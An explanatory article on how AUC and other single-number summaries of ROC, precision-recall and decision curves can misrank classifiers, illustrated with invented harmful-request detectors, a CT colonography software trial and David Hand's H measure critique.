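# Single-number summaries of safety and interpretability curves and what they conceal

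## How a curve becomes one number

A scalar summary is one number that stands in for a whole curve, such as the area under the curve or its height at one point. Evaluations of AI systems often produce curves. For example, a filter that screens requests to a chatbot will block more harmful requests if its operators make it stricter, but it will also block more harmless ones. Plotting the harmful requests blocked against the harmless requests blocked at each level of strictness gives a curve. Researchers comparing several filters usually compute one number from each curve and rank the filters by it. Medical researchers have long judged diagnostic tests in the same way, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

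Ranking systems by a single number from each curve is convenient and often harmless, but it sometimes puts the wrong system first. The best system depends on how common harmful cases are and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm, and the curve doesn't include either.

### From scores to a curve

A detector typically gives each request a score, and the operator sets a threshold and flags every request that scores at or above it. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Metz, 2006) describes two radiologists who are equally skilled at reading mammograms but use different thresholds. The one who recommends a biopsy at the slightest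 hint of abnormality finds more cancers but also sends more healthy patients for biopsy.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true positive rate (TPR) against its false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold moves. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those corners, and a perfect detector's curve passes through the top left. In use, the detector runs at a single point on the curve, called its operating point.

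The area under the ROC curve, known as the AUC or AUROC, is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect detector. It is the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and also the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes how to calculate it by comparing every positive with every negative. Each pair counts as one point if the positive scores higher and half a point if they tie, and the AUC is the total divided by the number of pairs.

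The case for averaging over the whole curve is practical. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) point out in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...* that evaluators often have to judge a classifier before anyone has chosen its threshold, for instance because different clinics will need different ones. Someone must still choose a threshold before the classifier is used.

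If one detector's curve lies on or above another's everywhere, the first detector dominates the second, and the AUC ranks them correctly. Choosing by AUC becomes a problem when the curves cross, because each detector is then better over part of the range.

### Two detectors whose curves cross

Suppose two detectors of harmful requests each have a curve made of two straight lines, which join a corner to (0,0) and to (1,1). Detector A's corner is at an FPR of 0.01 and a TPR of 0.60, so at that setting it flags 1% of harmless requests and 60% of harmful ones. Detector B's corner is at an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.90. An operator can reach any point on a line by flipping a weighted coin for each request to choose between the settings at the line's two ends.

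For a curve with a single corner, the area is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which gives 0.795 for A and 0.900 for B. Counting random pairs of one harmful and one harmless request gives the same answer. A flags the harmful request and passes the harmless one with probability 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594. It flags both or passes both with probability 0.402, and these ties count half, so the total is 0.594 + 0.201 = 0.795.

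By AUC, B is clearly better. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests, A catches 60% of the harmful ones and B catches 9%. The curves cross at an FPR of about 0.069, where both detectors catch about 62%. A is better below that rate, but this range covers only the first 7% of the axis and gives A about 0.018 of extra area. B is better over the remaining 93%, which gives it about 0.123. Most of that 93% doesn't matter in practice, since few operators would block a third or a half of all harmless requests.

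Metz warned radiologists that when curves cross, the test that does better in the clinically important range can have the lower AUC. One remedy is the partial AUC, the area under the curve over a limited range of false positive rates, but the analyst has to choose that range.

Crossing curves are common. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett revisited two earlier comparisons of learning algorithms. In the first, Andrew Bradley ran six algorithms on six medical data sets, and no algorithm's curve dominated the rest on any of them. In the second, by Provost, Fawcett and Ron Kohavi, an algorithm dominated on only one of ten data sets. Some of those curves nearly coincided, so not every crossing would have mattered much to a user.

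### Rare harms and precision

The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of truly positive cases in the traffic a detector monitors. The ROC curve does not depend on it, because the true and false positive rates are each calculated within a single class. This makes it easy to apply the same curve in different settings, but it also means that a detector with a good curve can produce alerts that are nearly all false when positives are rare.

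Suppose A and B each screen a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At its corner A raises about 10,000 false alarms and catches 60 harmful requests. B raises about 100,000 false alarms and catches 90. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful:

precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

For A it comes to about 0.6%, or one flagged request in 168. For B it is 0.09%, one in roughly 1,100.

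The same thing happens with real detectors. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied programs that read the record of an AI agent's actions, such as sending mail or making payments, and flag sessions in which an attacker has taken control. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, and with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, its precision at the same setting would be about 0.80 if half the sessions were attacks. Published test sets are much closer to this even split than to 2%. In the eleven evaluations the paper audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of each test set that also contained normal examples.

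The 2% is their assumption, since nobody knows the true share of hijacked sessions. They also found that precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on the share of harmless sessions that were difficult. An ROC curve therefore depends on the kind of negatives used, even though it doesn't depend on their number.

Some researchers deal with rare positives by using the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR. The area under it (AUPRC), unlike the AUC, depends on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues kept a set of artificial scores fixed and cut the share of positives from 50% to 1%. The AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, a common way to compute the AUPRC, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

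Changing the curve reverses the ranking of the two invented detectors when one request in 10,000 is harmful. Average precision is then about 0.0036 for A and 0.0008 for B. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it is 0.79 for A and 0.86 for B, so B ranks first again.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, constructed a starker reversal with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One detector had an ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while the other had areas of 0.875 and 0.038. They also proved that, on a given data set, one curve dominates another in the ROC plot if and only if it does so in the precision-recall plot. The two areas can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the curves cross. They warn that joining points with straight lines is correct in an ROC plot but wrong in a precision-recall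 plot, where in one of their examples it gave an area of 0.50 instead of 0.031.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes many researchers' view that the precision-recall area is the right number when positives are rare. Its proof sets the threshold at the score of each positive in turn and records the false positive rate. The AUC is one minus the average of those rates. The precision-recall area uses the same rates, but divides each by the share of all cases that the detector flags at that threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms among the highest scores weigh most. This weighting makes sense where false alarms are especially harmful, but McDermott and colleagues say that where misses are, a measure should reward fixing mistakes lower down the ranking, however rare the positives are. The choice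 between the two areas therefore has to take into account the harm from each kind of error, not just how rare positives are.

### Putting a price on a miss

Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost of running a detector at a given point as

base rate × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Imagine moving a little to the right along the ROC curve. The extra false positives add (1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm for each unit of FPR, and the extra catches save base rate × cost of a miss for each unit of TPR. The move pays as long as the curve is steep enough for the saving to exceed the addition. The best operating point is where the curve stops being that steep:

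slope = (1 − base rate)/base rate × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss

With 100 harmful requests in a million, the first fraction is 9,999. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the critical slope is about 10. A's curve has a slope of 60 up to its corner and 0.4 after it, so A should run at its corner. B's curve has a slope of only 9, just below the critical slope, so B is not worth switching on.

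Moving from no detector to A's corner adds 60 catches and 9,999 false alarms, or about 167 false alarms per catch. Moving from A's corner to B's adds 30 catches and about 90,000 false alarms, or about 3,000 per catch. Catching the last ten harmful requests requires flagging everything, which adds about 90,000 false alarms per catch. A's corner is therefore the right choice if one more catch is worth between about 167 and 3,000 false alarms, and B's is the right choice if it is worth between about 3,000 and 90,000.

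| A miss is as bad as | Cheapest choice | False alarms | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 167 false alarms | flag nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 167 to 3,000 | A at its corner | 9,999 | 60 |
| 3,000 to 90,000 | B at its corner | 99,990 | 90 |
| more than 90,000 | flag everything | 999,900 | 100 |

These boundaries move with the base rate. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, A would be the better choice only if a miss were as bad as about 17 to 300 false alarms. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should therefore pick B at that base rate, but should pick A if harmful requests are ten times rarer. Neither AUC changes with the base rate.

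For curves this simple, the AUC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so ranking by AUC is the same as ranking by TPR minus FPR. The cost formula gives the same ranking when the critical slope is 1, which in this stream of requests means treating a miss as being as bad as 9,999 false alarms. That weighting may be sensible for some harms, but someone could pick B for its AUC without considering it. Other measures make the weighting explicit. Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their stated harm relative to a miss. David Hand's H measure averages the loss over one distribution of relative harms that is the same for every classifier.

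The threshold can matter a good deal even when there is only one detector. Baygin and colleagues tried five rules for setting the threshold on one set of artificial scores, so all five thresholds were on the same curve, with the same AUC. Positives made up 10% of cases, and a miss was given 20 times the cost of a false alarm. The default threshold of 0.5 led to a total cost of 414 units per 1,000 cases. A rule that maximised F1, a popular average of precision and recall, raised the total to 473.5, while requiring a TPR of at least 0.95 lowered it to 274.

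### The convex hull

An operator who has both detectors can do better than with either one alone. The convex hull of a set of ROC curves is the tightest boundary around them that never bends inward. For A and B, it runs in straight lines from (0,0) to A's corner, then to B's corner, and then to (1,1), with slopes of 60, 3.33 and 0.11. These slopes determine the three boundaries in the table.

The middle stretch of the hull lies above both curves. At an FPR of 0.055, A alone catches about 62% of harmful requests and B 49.5%, but sending each request to A or B on the toss of a fair coin catches 75%. The area under the hull is about 0.926, higher than either AUC, and Provost and Fawcett prove that for any base rate and any costs, some point on the hull has the lowest expected cost. The coin is useful mainly when there is a hard cap on false alarms, since an operator who only wants the lowest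 cost can always use one of the hull's corners. The hull also depends on the data used to build it, and Davis and Goadrich insist on choosing its thresholds on separate tuning data before scoring them on the test set.

The hull can rule out a detector. Suppose a third detector has its corner at an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.70. Its AUC is 0.825, better than A's, but at that FPR the hull reaches a TPR of 0.73. No combination of base rate and error costs therefore makes the third detector the best choice, whereas A, with the lowest AUC of the three, is the best choice for a wide range of combinations. The third detector would suit only an operator who must keep the FPR below about 5% and is unwilling to mix A and B.

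Other evaluations of AI systems produce curves with different axes. Chatbot developers plot the share of harmful requests a model answers against the share of harmless ones it declines. Researchers looking for circuits, the small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, plot how much of the behaviour survives against how much of the network they keep. Other researchers cut a model's written reasoning short at successive points and record how often its answer stays the same. Evaluations of AI agents plot success against how long the task takes a human. Each of these curves has an axis on which someone must choose a point, such as a tolerable refusal rate or a circuit size.

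## The AUC dispute over CT scans for bowel polyps

CT colonography is a CT scan of the large bowel. Radiologists search it for polyps, the growths from which bowel cancer develops, and send anyone who seems to have one for a colonoscopy. Computer-assisted detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on the scan. Before licensing CAD software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants evidence that radiologists read scans better with the software than without it, and it strongly prefers that evidence in the form of an AUC. One group of radiologists and statisticians ran such a trial and came to believe that the AUC was misleading them about the radiologists who took part.

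### Ten readers and 107 patients

Halligan, Altman and colleagues (2006) reported the trial in *Computed tomographic colonography*. Ten radiologists new to colonography read scans from 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps. They read every scan twice, two months apart, once with the software and once without. With the software, sensitivity (the TPR) rose significantly for seven readers, and specificity (one minus the FPR) fell significantly for only one.

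In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015) later averaged the ten readers' results on 102 of the patients. Mean sensitivity rose from 39.1% to 53.2% with the software, and mean specificity fell from 94.1% to 88.0%. Among 100 patients with polyps and 100 without, readers using the software would correctly send about 14 more patients for colonoscopy and unnecessarily send about 6 more.

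The AUCs told a different story. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, found no correlation between the change in a reader's AUC and the change in the number of patients that reader diagnosed correctly. They examined five readers closely:

| Reader | Change in sensitivity (points) | Change in specificity (points) | AUC with the software |
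|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +4 | rose |
| 2 | +21 | −15 | fell |
| 3 | +22 | −11 | fell |
| 4 | +13 | −4 | fell |
| 5 | +21 | −8 | rose |

Reader 1 found no more patients with polyps than before, yet had one of the largest gains in AUC. Readers 2, 3 and 4 found many more, and their AUCs fell. Mallett and colleagues picked these five readers because they illustrated the problems best, so the table doesn't show how common such reversals are.

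The falls in AUC must come from the readers' confidence scores, or from the curves that the software fitted to them, rather than from a heavier weight on false alarms than the researchers used. If we ignore the confidence scores and use only each reader's yes-or-no reports, the curve has a single corner, and its area changes by half the sum of the two changes in the table. That area goes up for all five readers, by 0.02 for reader 1 and by between 0.03 and 0.065 for the others.

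### Zeros, ties and missing data

A yes-or-no report gives only one point on an ROC curve. To get a whole curve, the researchers asked readers to score each possible polyp from 1 to 100, using 25 or more for a confident finding and 1 to 24 for something that was probably not a polyp.

The readers rarely used the low scores. A normal bowel is full of harmless irregularities, and scoring them all was impractical. When readers thought they saw a polyp, they tended to be confident. Many patients therefore had no score, and the data manager or statistician gave them a zero so that the analysis could include them. Zero became the most common score for every reader, and the patients in whom the reader had reported something formed a separate cluster of higher scores.

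This broke an assumption of the usual software, which treats the scores of healthy and diseased patients as two bell curves. Metz's general answer to such complaints was that an ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it is enough that some stretching of the scale would make both groups roughly bell-shaped. That works for lopsided scores, but no stretching can separate patients who all have the same score. The patients scored zero included both healthy patients whom the reader had correctly cleared and patients whose polyps the reader had missed, and their scores could not distinguish them. Depending on the reader, only 15% to 47% of the 107 patients helped to shape the curve.

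The zeros also left no room for improvement. A better scan might make a radiologist more confident that a healthy bowel is healthy, but the score can't go below zero.

The remaining scores were not very consistent either. *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) reports that larger polyps received higher scores. It also cites an earlier survey in which radiologists gave ten different meanings for "high confidence", including that the image was good and that the finding looked familiar. Some researchers recommend training scan readers to spread their scores over the whole scale. Mallett and colleagues object that this makes the data better suited to the statistics but less like what radiologists do in a clinic.

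### Curves drawn where there were no patients

Because the readers raised few false alarms, all their data sat at the far left of the ROC plot. The average reader had an FPR of about 6% without the software, which left about 94% of the axis empty. An AUC needs a curve over the whole axis, so the rest of the curve has to be filled in without data.

Counting pairs fills it with a straight line from the last data point to the top right corner, because two patients with zeros tie and count half. A bell-curve model fills it with an arc that can rise well above that line. Mallett and colleagues calculated the AUC of each reader without the software in three ways:

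| Reader | Counting pairs | Standard bell-curve model | "Proper" bell-curve model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 4 | not calculated | not calculated | 1 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.641 |

A "proper" curve has a slope that falls steadily from left to right, so it can't dip below the diagonal. Metz recommended such models for small or weak data sets, where the standard model can produce odd shapes. For example, the standard model put reader 5 below chance. But the proper model doesn't establish which AUC is right for reader 2, whose AUC ranges from 0.737 to 0.952 depending on the method. That spread of 0.215 is about three times the difference typically found between two imaging tests in published comparisons, which is about 0.07.

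Without the software, reader 4 raised no false alarms, so the proper model gave a perfect AUC of 1, even though every reader in the trial missed at least a fifth of the patients with polyps. With the software, reader 4 found more of those patients but raised two false alarms, with confidence scores of 40 and 50, and the AUC fell to 0.84.

Mallett and colleagues then raised both of those scores to 70, and the AUC rose to 0.96. It should have fallen or stayed the same, because giving a healthy patient a higher score cannot increase the share of pairs in which the patient with polyps scores higher. The increase came entirely from the fitted curve. Reader 4 was not unusual in having so few false alarms to fit a curve to, since the median reader had two without the software.

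### Skill and caution

Metz died before this dispute, but his defence of ROC analysis applies to it. If one test has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity, those numbers alone can't show which test is better. The more sensitive test may separate sick from healthy patients better, or its readers may just be quicker to report disease. An ROC curve separates a reader's skill from the reader's caution, because a change in caution only moves the reader along the same curve. Radiologists can also use the AUC to compare tests without first agreeing on a threshold or a base rate.

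The colonography results are a good example of Metz's problem, since the software raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Suppose that the evidence a reader sees follows two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy patients and one for patients with polyps. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is then

d = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The average figures give d = 1.29 without the software and 1.26 with it, which correspond to AUCs of 0.82 and 0.81. On this model the software made no difference to skill. A reader without it could have found the same 53% of patients with polyps just by being less cautious, at an FPR of about 11%, against the 12% that readers had with the software.

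Mallett and colleagues respond to this objection by noting that a microscope also changes the threshold at which a laboratory can detect abnormal cells, and nobody dismisses it for that reason. They argue that what matters is whether more patients get the right diagnosis.

The calculation also assumes that a bolder reader could have found the missed polyps unaided, but a radiologist can only decide to report a shadow they have noticed. Low confidence scores should have helped to distinguish doubt from oversight by showing which patients each reader was unsure about, but readers seldom gave them. Halligan and colleagues found in the 2006 trial that readers were significantly more likely to detect polyps smaller than 10 mm when the software had correctly marked them, which is some evidence that it directed attention to real polyps. The fall in specificity suggests that readers also became more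 willing to report polyps in general. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain a bolder reader could have had without the software.

### Net benefit

A hospital deciding whether to buy the software can leave that question open if it is willing to say how bad a false alarm is. Let W be the number of false positives that are as bad as one missed patient, and p the base rate. For each person scanned, the software adds p × Δsensitivity true positives, where Δ means the change when readers use it. It also adds −(1 − p) × Δspecificity false positives. Dividing the false positives by W puts both in the same unit, so the gain in true positives, after paying for the false ones, is

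p × Δsensitivity + (1 − p) × Δspecificity / W

Dividing by p gives the gain per patient with polyps, which is the version that Halligan and colleagues propose:

net benefit = Δsensitivity + Δspecificity × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

Boone and colleagues applied it to the ten readers with a W of 6 and a base rate of 25%, their figure for polyps among people who come for screening. In 1,000 such people, 250 have polyps. With the software, readers identify about 35 more of them and raise about 46 more false alarms. At a W of 6, those false alarms offset 7.6 of the extra true positives, leaving 27.6, or 11% of the 250. The published estimate, averaged over readers, is 11.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1% to 18.9%.

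If polyps were rarer but sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the gain at W = 6 would fall to zero at a base rate of about 7% and become a loss below that.

The weak point is W, which the group had set at 3 for a second trial, with 16 experienced readers, after talking to clinical colleagues. The figure of 6 came from *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), in which Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical screening tests. The same experiment produced a figure of 2,250 false positives for one additional cancer, as opposed to a polyp. Metz had anticipated this difficulty. He found comparing tests by their greatest expected net benefit attractive in theory, but noted that people rarely do so because they can't agree on the costs.

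For the experienced readers, the value of W mattered less than how they used the software. With W at 6, the net benefit was 3.2% (with an interval that included zero) when they looked at the software's marks from the start, and 6.0% (with an interval from 1.2% to 10.5%) when they read the scan first and then checked it against the marks.

### Decision curves

When W is uncertain, one option is to calculate net benefit for a range of values. Vickers and Elkin introduced a plot of this kind in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Its horizontal axis shows the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would act. At that risk, the expected good from treating a sick patient equals the expected harm from treating a healthy one, so the threshold determines W. For example, a doctor who would send a patient for colonoscopy at a risk of one in seven, but not below, accepts six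 unnecessary colonoscopies for each useful one. W is then 6, and in general the threshold is 1/(1 + W).

The vertical axis shows net benefit, now for each strategy separately:

net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)/W

As Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain, the plot always includes two strategies that need no test, which are to treat everyone and to treat no one. The average figures for the ten inexperienced readers give these values per 1,000 people screened, in units of true positives:

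| W | Threshold probability | Reader alone | Reader with software | Colonoscopy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 43 | −500 |
| 3 | 25% | 83 | 103 | 0 |
| 6 | 14% | 90 | 118 | 125 |
| 10 | 9% | 93 | 124 | 175 |

Colonoscopy for no one scores zero at every W. The software is worth having if finding one more patient is worth at least about 1.3 false alarms, which is a low bar. But above a W of about 5.6, skipping the scan and sending everyone for colonoscopy is better, and the published W of 6 is just past that point. The net benefit of 11% is correct as a comparison between novices with and without the software, but it leaves out colonoscopy for everyone, which is better than either at W = 6. Experienced readers beat colonoscopy for everyone at that W, scoring about 133 on their own and 141 with the software's marks in view from the start. All this assumes that colonoscopy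 misses nothing and that the scan places no burden on the patient.

Readers of a decision curve look for the strategy with the highest net benefit over the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might hold. If the curves cross inside that range, people with different preferences should choose differently. A decision curve can also be reduced to an area, but *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* points out that an unweighted area treats every threshold in the range as equally likely. That is seldom reasonable, since most people would act on a much smaller risk of cancer than of appendicitis.

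### Faults of the scores and faults of the AUC

The zeros, the ties and the shifting meaning of "confidence" come from how the researchers collected the scores. They would not arise with a blood test, or with a program that gives every case a different score. The extrapolation arises because the AUC requires a curve over the whole axis, and the readers supplied data for only a small part of it. Together these problems explain the strangest results in the trial, including the perfect score for a reader who missed polyps.

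Even if the scores were perfect, the AUC would still include false positive rates that no clinic would accept, and leave out base rates and the consequences of errors. Halligan and colleagues add that a given gain in sensitivity adds less to the AUC at high specificity, where a screening test has to operate. David Hand also objects that the AUC implicitly weighs false positives against false negatives differently for different classifiers.

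The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Halligan and colleagues accept that the AUC is useful early in a test's development, before anyone knows where doctors will use it, and especially for tests that don't rely on a reader's judgement. They object that most radiological research concerns tests that are ready for the clinic, for which researchers know the base rate and can at least estimate the harm from errors.

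Current guidance for medical prediction models recommends both measures. In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's probability of disease. They checked whether each measure gives its best score when the model's probabilities are correct, and whether it either measures purely statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. Only F1 failed both tests. They recommend that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease.

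The calibration plot compares predicted risks with how often the disease occurs, which the AUC can't do. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions are all divided by ten. Its AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer is now told his risk is 4% and decides against a biopsy. The last plot on the list is the simplest, and its equivalent for confidence scores would have immediately shown the many zeros in the colonography trial. Mallett and colleagues searched the literature for similar reader studies that published their scores in this form and found three.

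## Hand's charge that the AUC hides a shifting cost ratio

The statistician David Hand argues in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that using the AUC means weighing misses against false alarms differently for each classifier. He likens this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling whoever has the larger number taller. His objection would hold even if every score were reliable and every curve complete. If he is right, the problem is widespread, since Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimated that by about 2012 more than 6,000 papers a year used the AUC.

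### From cost ratios to an average

Hand assumes that the harm from an error depends on the problem, not the classifier. A missed harmful request does the same damage whichever detector missed it. For any cost ratio, each detector's best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost. Evaluators who don't know the cost ratio can average these lowest costs over the possible ratios, with each ratio weighted by how likely they think it is. This distribution of cost ratios should be the same for every detector. Hand shows that the AUC is a rescaled average of this kind, but that its distribution comes from the detector's own scores.

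To see why, scale the costs so that one miss and one false alarm together cost 1. Let c be the cost of the false alarm, so that a miss costs 1 − c. If a miss is as bad as W false alarms, c is 1/(1 + W), the same quantity as the threshold probability on a decision curve. With a base rate of p, the expected cost per request at threshold t is

L(c, t) = c(1 − p)FPR(t) + (1 − c)p(1 − TPR(t))

Let f₁(t) and f₀(t) be the densities of the scores of harmful and harmless requests, meaning how thickly each group's scores cluster around t. Raising the threshold slightly avoids false alarms in proportion to (1 − p)f₀(t) and adds misses in proportion to p f₁(t). At the best threshold, T, the saving and the extra cost are equal:

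c(1 − p)f₀(T) = (1 − c)p f₁(T)

Solving for c gives

c = p f₁(T) / (p f₁(T) + (1 − p)f₀(T))

The right-hand side is the share of harmful requests among those that score T, so the operator should set the threshold at the score where a request's chance of being harmful equals c. That score depends on the detector, because f₁ and f₀ differ from one detector to another.

If w(c) is the distribution of cost ratios, the average of the lowest costs is

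L = ∫ L(c, T(c)) w(c) dc

When the ROC curve is smooth and its slope falls steadily, each c has its own T, so the same average can run over thresholds instead. Suppose it weights each threshold by m(T) = p f₁(T) + (1 − p)f₀(T), the density of all requests' scores. By the equation for c, c × m(T) is p f₁(T), and (1 − c) × m(T) is (1 − p)f₀(T). Substituting these gives

L = p(1 − p) [∫ FPR(T) f₁(T) dT + ∫ (1 − TPR(T)) f₀(T) dT]

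The first integral is the chance that a random harmless request outscores a random harmful one. The second is the same chance, calculated by drawing the harmless request first. Each equals 1 − AUC, so

L = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC)

The base rate is the same for every detector, so the detector with the highest AUC has the lowest L. But the weights m(T), and the weights on cost ratios that they imply, differ between detectors. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) describes a lender whose costs justify approving anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. One model may put six in ten applicants above that cutoff, and another only four in ten. The AUC weights each cutoff by how many applicants are near it, so it can give this lender's costs more weight under one model than under the other.

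### The weights behind two AUCs

Detectors A and B show how far apart the weights can be. Their curves consist of straight lines, and each line has one slope and therefore corresponds to one cost ratio. The AUC gives that ratio a weight equal to the share of requests whose scores fall on the line. With one harmful request in 10,000, the weights are:

| Detector | A miss is as bad as | Weight in the AUC |
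|---|---|---|
| A | 167 false alarms | 1% |
| A | 24,700 false alarms | 99% |
| B | 1,111 false alarms | 10% |
| B | 90,000 false alarms | 90% |

The two detectors share no cost ratio. Hand gives a similar example of two curves that both have an AUC of 0.75. In the AUC, the case where the two errors are equally bad has a weight of about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other.

Nothing stops us from scoring both detectors with A's weights, or both with B's. The next table gives the expected cost per million requests, in units of roughly one missed request, with each detector at its best threshold for each cost ratio:

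| Weights | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| from A's AUC | 41.0 | 14.9 |
| from B's AUC | 14.9 | 20.0 |

B is the better detector under A's weights, and A is better under B's. Ranking by AUC puts B first because it compares A's 41.0 with B's 20.0, each calculated under that detector's own weights. B may still be the right choice for a particular operator, but this comparison is not evidence of that.

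### One distribution for every detector

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same w(c) for every detector:

H = 1 − L/L_max

L_max is the average cost without a useful detector, when the operator can only flag everything or flag nothing. Flagging everything is cheaper when c is below p, so

L_max = (1 − p) ∫₀^p c w(c) dc + p ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc

H is therefore the fraction of this cost that the detector removes, from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes H as extending a measure for known costs to cases where the costs are uncertain.

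Fixing w(c) makes the comparison fair in Hand's sense, but the result still depends on which w(c) is chosen. Suppose two evaluators agree that a miss is as bad as either 1,000 or 10,000 false alarms, but disagree about which ratio is likelier. At 1,000, the total loss from running A is equivalent to 50 misses per million requests, while B is not worth switching on, which leaves all 100 harmful requests missed. At 10,000, the loss is equivalent to 41 misses with A and 20 with B.

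| Weight on 1,000 | Weight on 10,000 | Cost of A | Cost of B | H of A | H of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 45.5 | 60.0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 80% | 42.8 | 36.0 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The first evaluator should choose A and the second B. The order changes when the weight on 10,000 passes about 70%.

Hand wants evaluators to choose w(c) from their knowledge of the problem, but also to report H under a standard distribution so that others can compare results. He first proposed Beta(2,2) as the standard. Its density, w(c) = 6c(1 − c), is symmetric and peaks where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

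That default is a poor fit when positives are rare. One researcher who wrote to Hand and Anagnostopoulos had a base rate of only 0.032%. In card fraud, for example, checking a legitimate transaction may cost little more than a phone call, while missing a fraudulent one can cost thousands of dollars. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) therefore proposed Beta(1 + p, 2 − p), which peaks at c = p, where missing every positive costs as much as flagging every negative. When the classes are equal, this formula gives Beta(1.5,1.5), which is flatter than the Beta(2,2) that Hand and Anagnostopoulos say it reduces to.

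Most of the weight can lie far from the peak. With one harmful request in 10,000, the new default peaks where a miss is as bad as 9,999 false alarms. Yet half of its weight falls on cost ratios below about 2.4, and only about 1% on ratios above 167, the lowest at which either detector is worth using. As a result, H is about 0.005 for A and 0.001 for B. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, the same default gives an H of 0.42 for A and 0.67 for B. An evaluator who calculates H from that test set without correcting the base rate would therefore pick B, just as with the AUC.

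*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) also finds these distributions opaque. It points out that the peak moves if we measure costs on a log-odds scale, and that experts would struggle to say how wide the distribution should be. It recommends stating an interval of thresholds instead.

The choice of default doesn't always change which classifier scores higher. *Measuring classification performance* (Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams, 2019) compared two classifiers on 221 cases from a medical data set. Their H values were 0.48 and 0.37 under the new default, and 0.44 and 0.35 under a distribution that peaked at equal costs.

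H and the AUC also don't necessarily disagree by much. In Hand's one example with real data, two models of bank customers had AUCs of 0.567 and 0.591, and H values of 0.038 and 0.035. The ranking reverses, but both models are barely better than chance and the gaps are small. The example proves that the two measures can disagree, but it doesn't show how often the disagreement would lead someone to a bad choice.

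### Thresholds that ignore the costs

In the best-known reply, *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri accept Hand's algebra but consider it too optimistic to assume that operators will find the best threshold for every cost ratio. Some operators have never heard of ROC curves, and others choose a threshold that is best on their validation data but not on new data.

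They therefore pick a case at random and use its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. They also treat every value of c from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Because the threshold and c are now independent, only the average value of c matters, and that is one half. On a scale where equal costs make the expected cost the same as the error rate, the result is

expected cost = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC) + (p² + (1 − p)²)/2

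The last term is the same for every detector, so the AUC again ranks detectors by expected cost. The thresholds have the same distribution, m(T), as in Hand's derivation, but the cost ratio no longer determines the threshold, so we can't infer the cost ratio from the threshold. For every detector, each case is equally likely to supply the threshold, and each value of c is equally likely to apply.

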